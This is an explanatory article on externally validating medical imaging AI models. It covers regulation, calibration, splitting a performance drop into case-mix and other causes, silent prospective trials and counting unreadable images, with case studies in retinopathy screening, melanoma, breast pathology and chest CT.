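In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most imaging software by comparing it with a similar product already on the market. For software that moves urgent scans up the reading list, the FDA regulation 21 CFR 892.2080 requires enough test cases from important subgroups, such as patients with associated diseases and images from different equipment, to estimate accuracy and its confidence interval in each. The regulation sets no minimum number, so a cleared product may still have very wide intervals for treated patients. In nonbinding draft guidance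 from January 2025, the FDA also recommended test data that are independent of the development data and represent the intended patients.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have clinical evidence that a product performs as claimed under the normal conditions of its intended use. For most diagnostic software, an independent body checks that evidence before sale.

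Article 10 of the EU's AI Act also requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and to reflect the geographical and clinical setting. These requirements don't apply to imaging software yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those products include medical devices.

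Neither the FDA nor EU law requires a manufacturer to test its model at every hospital that buys it. A hospital whose patients differ from the training cohort has to ask for subgroup results or collect its own.

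## Measuring performance and explaining a drop

Once the frozen model has scored the external cohort, investigators can calculate its performance from each patient's score and diagnosis. Explaining why it did worse than in the internal test is harder, because a different mix of patients, a new scanner and a stricter definition of the disease can all lower the same performance measure.

### What to report

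| Result | Why readers need it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | Measures how well the model ranks patients, whatever the threshold | A threshold that no longer suits the scores |
| **Sensitivity and specificity at the frozen threshold** | Give the missed cases and false alarms the hospital would have had | Whether poor ranking or shifted scores caused the errors |
| **Calibration intercept and slope** | Show whether predicted probabilities are too high, too low or too extreme | Errors in different groups that cancel out |
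| **Results by stage, treatment and referral source** | Show which patients the errors affect, and let other hospitals reweight the results | Differences within each group |

Each figure needs a confidence interval and the number of patients behind it. For the AUC, investigators often use the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the cohort, allowing repeats, until they have a new cohort of the same size, and then recalculate the AUC. They do this a thousand times or more, and the range of the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. If some patients had several scans, investigators have to draw patients rather than scans, because two scans of one tumour carry less information than scans of two tumours.

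The PPV is also useful, but only when reported with the prevalence. Jaspers and colleagues cite earlier work that lists performance assessment, recalibration and setting the rule that turns scores into decisions as three steps where a change in prevalence needs special care.

### Calibration intercept and slope

Both numbers compare predicted with actual risk on the scale of log-odds, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. Investigators fit this line to the external patients:

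log-odds of disease = a + b × (log-odds the model predicted)

If the predictions are right, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1.

A calibration slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too moderate. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. Overfitted models often have a slope below 1 because they have learned chance patterns in the training cohort that make their predictions too extreme.

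Investigators usually estimate the intercept separately, with the slope set to 1, so it measures only whether predictions are too high or too low overall. If only prevalence changes, the intercept changes but the slope does not. A fall in prevalence from 50% to 5% divides every patient's odds of disease by 19, so the intercept becomes ln(1/19), or about −2.9.

*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* gives a real example, though its model predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy and doesn't read images. In 100 external patients, the AUC was 0.718, compared with 0.708 in development, and the calibration slope was 1.13. But the intercept was −1.04, so the true odds were about 35% of the predicted odds, and a patient with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 26%. Only 25 of the patients developed the inflammation, and the AUC's interval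 was 0.58 to 0.83, so the model's ability to rank patients by risk may have changed more than the two AUCs suggest.

### How the AUC can hold steady while the threshold fails

Suppose a model flags any patient who scores 0.30 or higher. Three healthy patients score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and three patients with the disease score 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, so the model classifies all six correctly. A new scanner then adds 0.20 to every score. The AUC is still 1, because every diseased patient still scores higher than every healthy one. But the healthy patients now score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45, so the model flags all of them and specificity falls from 100% to zero.

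Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found a milder version of this in real X-rays. They trained seven types of neural network on each of four public collections, set the thresholds on patients from the same collection, and tested the networks on the other three without changing the thresholds. In most of the external tests, sensitivity was very high and specificity very low. One network, trained at Stanford and tested on X-rays from a Boston hospital, had an AUC, averaged over six labels, of 0.742 on the Stanford X-rays and 0.696 on the Boston ones. Sensitivity rose from 89% to 90%, but specificity fell from 63% to 21%.

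These tests showed poor ranking of patients as well as a threshold problem. Another network's AUC fell from 0.828 to 0.563 with the same change in patients, and adjusting the threshold can't improve how a model ranks them.

### Splitting a drop into parts

The hypothetical model from the discussion of disease stage had a sensitivity of 88% in its training cohort and a stage-weighted average sensitivity of 70.5% for the referred patients. Suppose the hospital now runs the external test and observes a sensitivity of 66%.

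| | Early disease | Advanced disease | All diseased patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal test** | 12 of 20 (60%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 88% |
| **Internal results, external case mix** | 60% × 0.7 | 95% × 0.3 | 70.5% |
| **External test** | 76 of 140 (54%) | 56 of 60 (93%) | 66% |

Sensitivity has fallen by 22 points. The change in stage mix would account for 17.5 of them (88 − 70.5) even if the model worked as well at each stage as before. The other 4.5 points (70.5 − 66) need another explanation. Early disease contributes 4.0 of these and advanced disease only 0.5, so the early cases are the ones to examine.

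With so few patients, the 4.5 points may be due to chance alone. The 70.5% depends heavily on the 20 early cases in the internal test, and the 95% margin of error on the 4.5 points is about 16 points either way. Even with ten times as many patients in both cohorts, the margin would still be about 5 points. The 17.5 points are less likely to be due to chance, since their margin is about 11 points.

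The split also depends on which case mix the investigators use. If they apply the external results to the internal mix instead, they get 0.2 × 54% + 0.8 × 93%, or 85.5%. Poorer performance within stages then accounts for only 2.5 points of the drop, and case mix accounts for 19.5. The within-stage figure is smaller because the model's performance fell most in early disease, which is rarer in the internal cohort. The 4.5-point figure is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to use the model, because it reflects the hospital's own patients. Developers checking whether the model still works on the kind of patient they trained it for would use the 2.5-point figure. Azizmalayeri and colleagues took this second approach with the Dutch heart-valve patients, and they warn that it is not very informative if few of the external patients resemble the training cohort.

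The same method works for specificity, with look-alike conditions in place of stages. For the AUC, each internal patient gets a weight equal to their group's share of the external cohort divided by its share of the internal one. Early cases in the example get 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and advanced cases get 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Because the weights are unequal, the 100 diseased patients provide only about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones.

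When several traits differ, investigators can derive the weights from a membership model because the combinations are too many to tabulate. They fit the model separately to patients with and without the disease so that a difference in prevalence doesn't distort the weights. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, by De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, presents a method of this kind for separating differences between samples from a model's failure to generalise.

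This analysis assumes that both cohorts recorded the relevant traits in the same way. If the records say only "stage I", any effect of tumour size ends up in the unexplained 4.5 points. Those points reflect whatever the investigators didn't measure, so they shouldn't all be attributed to the model. Each stratum also needs enough internal patients. If the developers excluded everyone with previous surgery, reweighting can't show how the model would have performed on them.

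### A poor model, or patients who are harder to tell apart

A low external AUC can mean that the model is wrong or that the patients are more similar in their risk of disease. Suppose that at one clinic half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk, while at another the risks are 40% and 60%. A model that predicts every risk exactly has an AUC of 0.90 at the first clinic and 0.60 at the second.

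Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values to separate these two readings. The main benchmark is the AUC that the model would have in the external patients if all its predictions were right. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the model's predicted probability for each external patient.
2. Ignore the real diagnosis and draw an invented one with that probability, so that a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has the disease in 30% of draws.
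3. Repeat this at least 100 times per patient and calculate the AUC against the invented diagnoses.

A benchmark below the development AUC means the external patients are harder to tell apart than the development patients. If the observed AUC is below the benchmark, the model's predictions are wrong for the external patients.

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, tried the method on simulated patients and on a formula that predicts death within six months of a head injury. They built the formula on one trial and tested it on 14 other studies, including SLIN and HIT II.

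| | Development AUC | Benchmark AUC | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation: patients more alike, model right** | 0.92 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.88 |
| **Simulation: patients more varied, model wrong** | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| **Head injury, SLIN** | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| **Head injury, HIT II** | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

In the simulations, comparing only the development and observed AUCs would have led to the wrong conclusion both times. The model whose AUC fell was correct. The other model was wrong, but its AUC stayed at 0.92 because its patients were so varied. A permutation test that other researchers had proposed as a one-step check was misleading in the same way. It found a difference between the cohorts in 18–39% of samples when the model was correct and in only 1–3% when it was wrong.

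The formula had almost the same observed AUC in both head-injury studies, but for different reasons. SLIN's patients were more alike, and the formula ranked them about as well as it could have. HIT II's patients were more varied, so a correct formula should have reached an AUC of 0.77. When Nieboer and colleagues refitted the formula to HIT II's patients, the AUC rose to 0.73. Refitting would not have helped in SLIN, where better ranking would have required new information about each patient.

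The hospital has a low AUC either way, so knowing the cause mainly helps with deciding what to try next.

The benchmark is harder to trust for image models. It is valid only if the scores are calibrated probabilities, and neural networks' scores often aren't. It also relies on the model's own scores to measure how similar the patients are. If a new scanner blurs small tumours and the network gives almost everyone a middling score, the benchmark falls along with the AUC, and a technical fault looks like a difficult group of patients. Having radiologists read the same images helps check for this. If they still find the tumours, the patients don't explain the drop. If they also do worse, as in the breast ultrasound study from China, either the cases or the images are harder.

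### Other explanations and how to check them

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| **Scanner or protocol** | Compare scanners within the external cohort, among similar patients. Where possible, scan the same tissue slides on both machines or rebuild the same CT data with the training hospital's settings |
| **Different labels or reference standard** | Have one panel relabel a sample from both cohorts without knowing the scores or the hospital |
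| **Learned shortcut** | Compare images with and without the suspected feature, separately for patients with and without the disease. Cover the feature and score the image again |
| **Overfitting** | Run the frozen model on new patients from the training hospital |
| **Chance** | Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two results, not just for each one |

Some popular checks show only that a cause is possible. Rafferty and Rajan trained a separate network to identify which collection an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. A diagnostic network could use the same clues, but this result doesn't prove that it does. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that every detector tested could distinguish new sites' slides from the original ones, yet detecting a shift didn't reliably predict a loss of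 accuracy. Checking the labels is more direct. When Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review labels that software had extracted from written reports, the radiologists often disagreed with the labels.

Investigators can also try to put a number on each cause. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, did so for networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI. They used weights to estimate what would happen if only the images changed, or only the way experts drew the outlines. Since the answer depends on which change comes first, as in the sensitivity example, they averaged over both orders, a method from game theory called Shapley values. (For that example, the average is 18.5 points for case mix and 3.5 for everything else.)

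When Gordaliza and colleagues tested networks against a different expert's outlines, their method attributed an average loss of 7.4% in overlap to the outlines and 1.6% to the images. When they tested on a different hospital's scans, it attributed 6.5% to the images and 2.6% to the outlines. In both tests, the method attributed more of the loss to the factor that had changed, as one would hope, but the standard deviations of the two larger figures were about 9%, and the data came from only 53 patients. The researchers haven't yet tried the method on artificial data where the true causes are known.

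### Atypical breast lesions on pathology slides

Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, went further than most in testing explanations one at a time. Their models classify digitized microscope slides of breast tissue as benign, atypical (abnormal growth that isn't cancer but may lead to surgery) or malignant. Four large pretrained networks turned small patches of each slide into lists of numeric features, and a smaller network combined these to classify the slide.

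The researchers trained four models on BRACS, a public collection of 547 slides from 189 patients. They set a triage threshold to catch at least 94% of slides with atypical or malignant tissue. Then they applied the models and threshold unchanged to 118 slides from a hospital in Granada, Spain, and ran one of the models on 517 cases from HISTAI, a public archive. They wrote down their main hypotheses before seeing the results.

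| | BRACS, internal test | Granada | HISTAI (one model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC, averaged over the three classes** | 0.86–0.88 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.78 |
| **Specificity at the frozen threshold** | 48–53% | 0–7% | 22% |

Sensitivity held up in both external groups, but in Granada the models flagged nearly all of the 50 benign slides, which makes them useless for triage. The average AUC barely reflected this problem, or the models' failure to rank atypical slides above benign ones, because they still separated cancer from everything else fairly well there. For benign against atypical slides alone, the AUC fell from 0.75–0.79 in BRACS to 0.45–0.60 in Granada, which is close to guessing.

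Hernandez and colleagues first tested whether case mix explained the drop. They reweighted the BRACS results to Granada's mix of lesions and predicted an AUC of 0.77–0.83 for separating benign from atypical slides. Granada's mix should therefore have been slightly easier, so the recorded lesion types explained none of the drop. The team also re-estimated how common each class was in Granada, and prevalence didn't explain the shift either. Instead, the scores of benign slides had moved towards those of lesions by 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations.

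The remaining possible cause was the images themselves. A classifier could perfectly separate single patches from the two sources (AUC 1.00), even when the patches showed only fat, which has no diagnostic value. It must have been using differences in how the laboratories prepared or scanned the slides, and the two sources did use different makes of scanner. The benign slides' features had also shifted in almost exactly the direction that separated the sources (a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). This second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because both directions measure the difference between Granada's slides and those in BRACS, so they were likely to agree.

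Removing the differences between the images mostly failed to restore specificity, as it should have done if they had caused the drop. Matching the average and spread of every feature to BRACS raised specificity by only 3 to 5 percentage points in three of the models. In the fourth, specificity rose from 0% to 45%, but sensitivity dropped from 100% to 87%. Erasing the feature direction that separated the sources and retraining gave similar results. Adjusting the slides' colours clearly raised specificity in two of the four models, but in HISTAI it lowered specificity from 22% to 15%. Retraining one model to ignore a slide's source, using unlabelled HISTAI slides, raised its specificity in Granada from 3% to 17%. Setting a new threshold on 100 local slides didn't solve the problem either.

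Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the images differ in more than colour, in ways these corrections don't address. That seems the most likely explanation, but unrecorded differences between the patients could also contribute. Scanning the same glass slides on both machines would show how much of the drop is due to the scanner.

The study also separated the effect of labels from that of the model. BRACS labels each slide by its most severe lesion, so a slide with both atypical tissue and early cancer counts only as cancer. Of the slides on which atypical ductal hyperplasia, the most important atypical lesion, was marked, only 39% had that label. In Granada, a pathologist picked slides with a single type of lesion. On these, the AUC for telling atypical hyperplasia from cancer confined to the milk ducts was 0.92–0.96, compared with 0.67–0.70 in BRACS. Giving slides with mixed lesions a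 single label therefore probably explains part of the poor internal result, although single-lesion slides may also be easier to read.

Clean labels didn't help the models distinguish atypical hyperplasia from the harmless kind. The AUC for this distinction in Granada was 0.21–0.41, meaning that the models tended to rank harmless slides as more suspicious than atypical ones. The comparison involved only 19 slides, but all four models erred in the same direction.

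BRACS also tested whether the models were failing to find atypical lesions or misclassifying them. Giving a model only the patches inside the lesion helped a little. Classifiers trained on individual lesions, one for each pair of neighbouring diagnoses, raised the AUC by another 0.06 to 0.29. The models' errors therefore came mostly from classifying lesions rather than finding them, so software that only located the lesion wouldn't fix the problem.

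### When the external result is better

A rise in AUC needs explaining as much as a fall does. *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) tested a model for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The model came second in a 2020 contest run by the Radiological Society of North America. On CT scans of 1,038 patients in Dresden, 511 of whom had an embolism, its AUC was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 0.95), up from 0.89 in the original work. Sensitivity was 80% and specificity 97%.

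| Location of the clot nearest the heart | Patients | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Central arteries** | 136 | 0 | 100% |
| **Lobar or segmental (mid-sized) arteries** | 303 | 55 | 82% |
| **Subsegmental (smallest) arteries only** | 72 | 45 | 38% |

Hahlbohm and colleagues suggest that the model misses subsegmental clots partly because it wasn't trained specifically to find them. The contest was about clots in larger arteries. Small clots are also harder for anyone to see, and without radiologists' results on the same scans it isn't clear how much further training would help. The 38% is a better guide to how well the model finds subsegmental clots than the article's AUC of 0.48, which would normally suggest guessing. That AUC compares scans with subsegmental clots to all other scans, including those with large clots, which a good model should score higher.

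Another hospital can use these figures to predict the model's sensitivity on its own patients. In Dresden, 14% of the patients with an embolism had only subsegmental clots. At a hospital where 10% of such patients had central clots, 60% had lobar or segmental clots and 30% had only subsegmental clots, the expected sensitivity would be about 70%.

The Dresden cohort may have been easier than the original one. The researchers left out patients whose radiology reports were unclear about whether there was a clot, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The Dresden scans also had thinner slices (1 mm, compared with 2–3 mm in the contest), which may have helped. The researchers rechecked the 17 false alarms and found that five were real clots missed in the initial labelling, but they rechecked only 30 of the 527 patients recorded as having no clot. They traced one false alarm to a chest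 drain by covering different parts of the image in turn and checking how the score changed.

The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the Dresden patients, so the 80% and 97% don't show how a frozen threshold would perform either. When they simulated a prevalence of 5% by randomly dropping patients with clots, sensitivity rose to 84%. Random removal shouldn't change sensitivity at a fixed threshold, so they probably chose a new one for each simulated group.

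Seidel, Theis and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based detection of acute pancreatitis on abdominal contrast-enhanced CT*, report a larger rise. Their model for detecting an inflamed pancreas had an AUC of 0.89 on internal patients and 0.99 on 95 patients from another German hospital. They think a spectrum effect is partly responsible, because most of the external patients with pancreatitis had unmistakable signs on the scan, while the internal ones included subtle cases. Consistent with this, sensitivity rose from 80% to 98%, but specificity rose only from 82% to 85%.

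Reweighting by recorded severity would have missed the effect. Severe cases, with dead tissue in the pancreas, made up 32% of the external pancreatitis scans and 18% of the internal ones, but in the internal test the model had done only slightly better on severe cases than on milder ones. The disease's visibility on the scan mattered more, but nobody had recorded it. Seidel and colleagues suspect the same effect, in reverse, hurt another team's model, whose AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.85 on outside patients. Its developers may have relied too heavily on healthy people and obvious cases.

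## Running the model prospectively without acting on its output

In a silent run, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, the hospital runs the frozen model on live cases as they arrive, hides its output from the treating clinicians, and later compares the scores with the diagnoses. This avoids much of the selection in archives, which tend to contain too many obvious cases because investigators can only use patients with saved scans and settled diagnoses.

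### What an archive leaves out

An archive leaves out technical failures, as well as blurred first attempts and patients without a confirmed diagnosis. If the link between the scanner and the model fails for an afternoon, a retrospective test won't reveal it, because investigators copy the files later and retry until the transfer works. The patients in an archive also reflect past referral habits, which may have changed.

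*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing an infant's hydronephrosis (a kidney swollen with urine). Its AUC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the silent run, no better than guessing. The team found that the infants' ages, the balance between left and right blocked kidneys, and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two independent silent datasets. No clinician had seen the first version's scores, so those scores couldn't have affected anyone's treatment.

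### Setting up a silent run

1. Fix the model, the threshold, the intended patients and the analysis plan, and get approval. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that US ethics committees can usually review such studies quickly, but must also decide whether the software counts as a medical device.
2. Enrol every eligible patient in order of arrival, using the hospital's scheduling system. A list taken from the model's own log would omit every scan that never reached it.
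3. Record a score for each patient or the reason there isn't one. The scan may not have been sent, the software may have rejected it or crashed, or the score may have arrived too late to be useful.
4. Hide the output. In an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities* (2026), neither radiologists nor other clinicians could see it, and the team reviewed it afterwards.
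5. Collect diagnoses in the same way for flagged and unflagged patients, from people who don't know the scores.
6. Apply the acceptance rule once, when the planned number of patients with the disease have a diagnosis.

An acceptance rule for the invented district hospital might require the model to produce a score for at least 95% of scans, and the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity to be above 80%, with missing scores counted as misses. A stopping rule is for problems that can't wait. If the true sensitivity were 90%, the model would miss six or more of the first 20 diseased patients only about 1% of the time, so six misses would be a good reason to stop and investigate. If the team then repairs a fault, they need to start counting again with new patients.

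The plan also has to cover dangerous findings that the hidden model flags and the radiologist misses. Once the radiologist's report is final, a doctor outside the treating team could review these scans and contact the patient if necessary. That doctor also needs to review a random sample of unflagged scans, since reviewing only flagged ones would inflate the estimate of the model's sensitivity.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers name and report them. Researchers who describe their test as "silent" may therefore not have logged failures.

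### Counting unreadable images

Suppose a clinic photographs the eyes of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have an eye disease. The software rejects the photographs of 200 people, 30 of whom have the disease. Among the other 800, it flags 67 of the 70 people with the disease and 37 of the 730 without it.

| How the study counts the 200 people | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaves them out** | 67/70 = 96% | 693/730 = 95% | 104 of 800 |
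| **As not flagged** | 67/100 = 67% | 863/900 = 96% | 104 of 1,000 |
| **As flagged** | 97/100 = 97% | 693/900 = 77% | 304 of 1,000 |

How to count these people depends on what the clinic does with them. If it tells them to come back next year, they count as not flagged, and the clinic misses a third of the disease. If it sends them all to a specialist, it misses very little but makes almost three times as many referrals. If the analysis leaves them out, its results won't apply to either clinic.

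Investigators often don't know how many of the patients whose images were rejected have the disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were unreadable. At the next screening, 10.0% had retinopathy, 61.6% didn't, and 28.4% had unreadable photographs again. The share with retinopathy at that point was therefore between 10% and 38%. If the same range applied to the 200 people in the example, sensitivity could be from 46% to 74% when unreadable images are counted as not flagged.

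### Google's retinopathy system in Thailand and India

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. For moderate or worse disease, the system's sensitivity was 96.8% and its specificity was 95.6%. Those figures exclude the 4,595 of 29,943 images that were ungradable.

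Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who were using the system in 11 Thai clinics. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses often took the photographs in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of them. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Slow internet delayed uploads, and one nurse described screening only 10 patients in two hours. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers then changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images before patients were referred.

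*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported the accuracy results. Among 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, the model's sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was 91.4% and its specificity was 95.4%. The retina specialists who checked each image had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity. This live test was not silent, because the clinics received the results immediately. It also excluded people with previous laser treatment or surgery on the retina, so it provides no evidence about them.

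The fall in sensitivity from 96.8% to 91.4% may not be due to the move to real clinics, because the two studies defined disease differently. An earlier retrospective Thai study of sight-threatening disease, which is closer to the prospective definition, found a sensitivity of 95.0% at patients' first screening and 90.1% at their second. The prospective result lies between these, so it isn't clear that accuracy fell.

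In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked the system after it had screened about 600,000 people there. They drew a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient, taken at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. For sight-threatening disease, sensitivity was 95.9% and specificity was 94.9%, similar to the retrospective results. For severe retinopathy alone, the figures were 97.0% and 96.4%.

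These figures again cover only readable photographs. Brant and colleagues also kept only images on which three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. The system rejected 20.9% of the sample, while the graders found 13.1% ungradable. The graders saw severe retinopathy in 146 photographs, and the system graded four of these too low. Four errors give a sensitivity of 97.0% only if the system graded about 134 of the 146, so it must have rejected about 12. Counting those as misses lowers sensitivity to about 89%.

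In India, the rule was to refer patients with ungradable images, so every severe case in the sample would have been referred. But poor image quality was a more common reason for referral than the retinopathy grade, because the system rejected 947 photographs and graded only 674 as moderate or worse retinopathy. It rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people.

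Other retinopathy systems have done worse in the field. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) tested one built on hospital photographs of dilated eyes. When field workers in India used it on handheld-camera photographs of undilated eyes, its sensitivity was 72.1% and its specificity was 85.7%. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), sensitivity ranged from 60% to 98% across systems, and specificity from 14% to 96%.

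### The PROVE-AI melanoma study

A prospective result can also look much worse than a retrospective one just because the retrospective patients were easier to diagnose. In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) tested ADAE, the winner of a 2020 contest to recognise melanoma in magnified photographs of the skin. They enrolled patients at a New York cancer centre who had already agreed to a biopsy.

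| Lesions | Number | Melanomas | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contest test set, all images** | 10,982 | – | 0.949 |
| **Contest test set, biopsy-confirmed only** | – | – | 0.854 |
| **Prospective study** | 603 | 95 | 0.857 |
| **Biopsied in the same period but not enrolled** | 408 | 25 | 0.862 |

As the second row shows, the algorithm ranked biopsied lesions no better in the contest than in the clinic, so the drop from 0.949 to 0.857 is not evidence that it performed worse in the clinic. The full contest set also contained lesions without a biopsy result, many of which were probably easy to recognise as harmless.

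Few studies make the check in the last row. The dermatologists didn't enrol everyone, and melanoma was much more common among the lesions they enrolled (16%) than among those they didn't (6%). This selection doesn't seem to have distorted the AUC, although 25 melanomas is a small number to judge by.

The frozen threshold, set for 95% sensitivity on the contest images, gave a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 37.4%. The algorithm therefore flagged 318 of the 508 lesions that weren't melanoma. Specificity was 24% in patients aged 65 or over, compared with 46% in younger patients.

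The dermatologists saw the scores, so the run wasn't silent. But every lesion was biopsied whatever its score, and the pathologists didn't know the scores, which protected the accuracy figures from bias almost as well as hiding the output would have.

In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) found only 11 prospective melanoma studies, five of which reported how a model performed alone. Pooled sensitivity was 80.9% and specificity 75.6%, but sensitivity ranged from 16.4% to 100% between tests, so the averages are of little use for predicting how any one product will perform. Nine of the 11 studies preselected suspicious or pigmented lesions.

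A 2024 study at eight German hospitals also tested ADAE. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that the algorithm had higher sensitivity than the dermatologists but lower specificity. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues excluded the German study's results for the algorithm because its researchers had collected the images prospectively but scored them afterwards. Scoring images later can give a valid estimate of accuracy, but it can't reveal failed uploads or slow connections.

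### Acute heart failure on chest CT

The same limitation applies to a study in which accuracy rose. *Artificial intelligence for detecting acute heart failure on chest CT* (Miger, Ørting and colleagues, 2026) describes a model developed on scans of patients at a Copenhagen hospital who needed an urgent chest CT for any reason. In acute heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs, where it shows on CT. Software outlines the heart, lungs and vessels, and the model then combines 12 measurements, including lung density, the volume of fluid around the lungs and the patient's age. In the internal test, its AUC was 0.87.

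They then applied the model, without retraining, to 234 patients aged 50 or over who had come to the same hospital's emergency department with breathlessness. Radiologists had reported heart failure in 61 of them (26%). The AUC was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 0.98).

| What the threshold achieved in development | Sensitivity in the new patients | Specificity in the new patients |
|---|---|---|
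| **Best combination of the two** | 89% | 89% |
| **90% sensitivity** | 97% | 74% |
| **90% specificity** | 66% | 96% |

Two scans received no score because of an error retrieving data from the image archive. The patients enrolled between 2017 and 2019, and the researchers scored their scans later, so this wasn't a silent run on live cases.

Miger and colleagues attribute the rise to a more uniform group of patients and to better reference diagnoses, since the radiologists were looking closely for heart failure. The first explanation is only partly convincing. Uniform scans probably helped, as all the new patients had the same low-dose scan without contrast dye, while the development scans came from many machines and protocols. But patients with similar risks of disease are harder to rank, which lowers the AUC. A likelier explanation seems to be that heart failure severe enough to bring someone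 to hospital is easier to see than mild congestion in a patient scanned for another reason. This fits with the seven cases the model missed, which had less pronounced signs.

Better diagnoses could account for the whole difference. For development, the researchers used software to extract the diagnoses from routine reports. If a share *f* of the scans labelled as heart failure are wrong, and the errors are random, then

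measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − *f*)

If the true AUC were 0.95 and 18% of these labels were wrong, the measured AUC would be 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.82, or 0.87. The model could therefore have been just as good during development. Nobody has shown that the error rate was that high, but radiologists could check by relabeling a sample of the development scans.

The researchers checked whether the new result depended on the radiologists' reports. They compared the scores with six other definitions of heart failure, including readings by two chest radiologists who knew nothing else about the patients and diagnoses by cardiologists who hadn't looked at the CT images. The AUC stayed between 0.91 and 0.96.

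The study is good evidence that a change of patients doesn't always harm a model. Yu and colleagues found that most models lose accuracy elsewhere, but whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how hard the new patients are to diagnose and how reliable their labels are. The model was tested at only one hospital, so the study doesn't show how it would perform on another hospital's scanners. An AUC of 0.95 in breathless patients also doesn't justify using the model on every urgent chest CT, where the only available figure is still 0.87.

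The model's ranking of patients improved, but its probabilities did not. The Brier score was 0.16, while giving every patient a 26% risk would have scored 0.19. Heart failure was present in only about 7% of the training data, so the model probably underestimated the risk in a group where the condition was almost four times as common.

### How rare prospective evidence is

For many diseases, no comparison of this kind exists. Ding, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT*, pooled 15 studies published by September 2025 and describe all of them as retrospective, although they scored three as prospective in their quality assessment and don't explain why. Pooled sensitivity was 92% and specificity 96%. On scans taken 3 to 36 months before diagnosis, when finding the cancer would help most, sensitivity was 73% and specificity 92%.

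Those figures are probably optimistic even for retrospective tests, because Ding and colleagues used the best-performing model from each study. A hospital that wants to screen routine CT scans for pancreatic cancer can't use them to estimate how many scans would fail or how many flags would lead to needless tests.

*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (2025) describes a silent run outside radiology. It tested EAGLE, a model that predicts from microscope slides whether a lung cancer has an EGFR mutation. The team ran EAGLE on slides as the laboratory scanned them. These slides didn't exist when the team finalised the model, so they couldn't have been used to train it. The paper reports that EAGLE performed well enough for clinical use.

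A successful silent run at one hospital doesn't establish how well the model will perform at another. In *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* (2026), an independent retrospective test, EAGLE's AUC was 0.89 on a public collection and 0.83 on 1,759 patients from another hospital. The AUC of a second model, DeepGEM, fell from 0.88 to 0.68.

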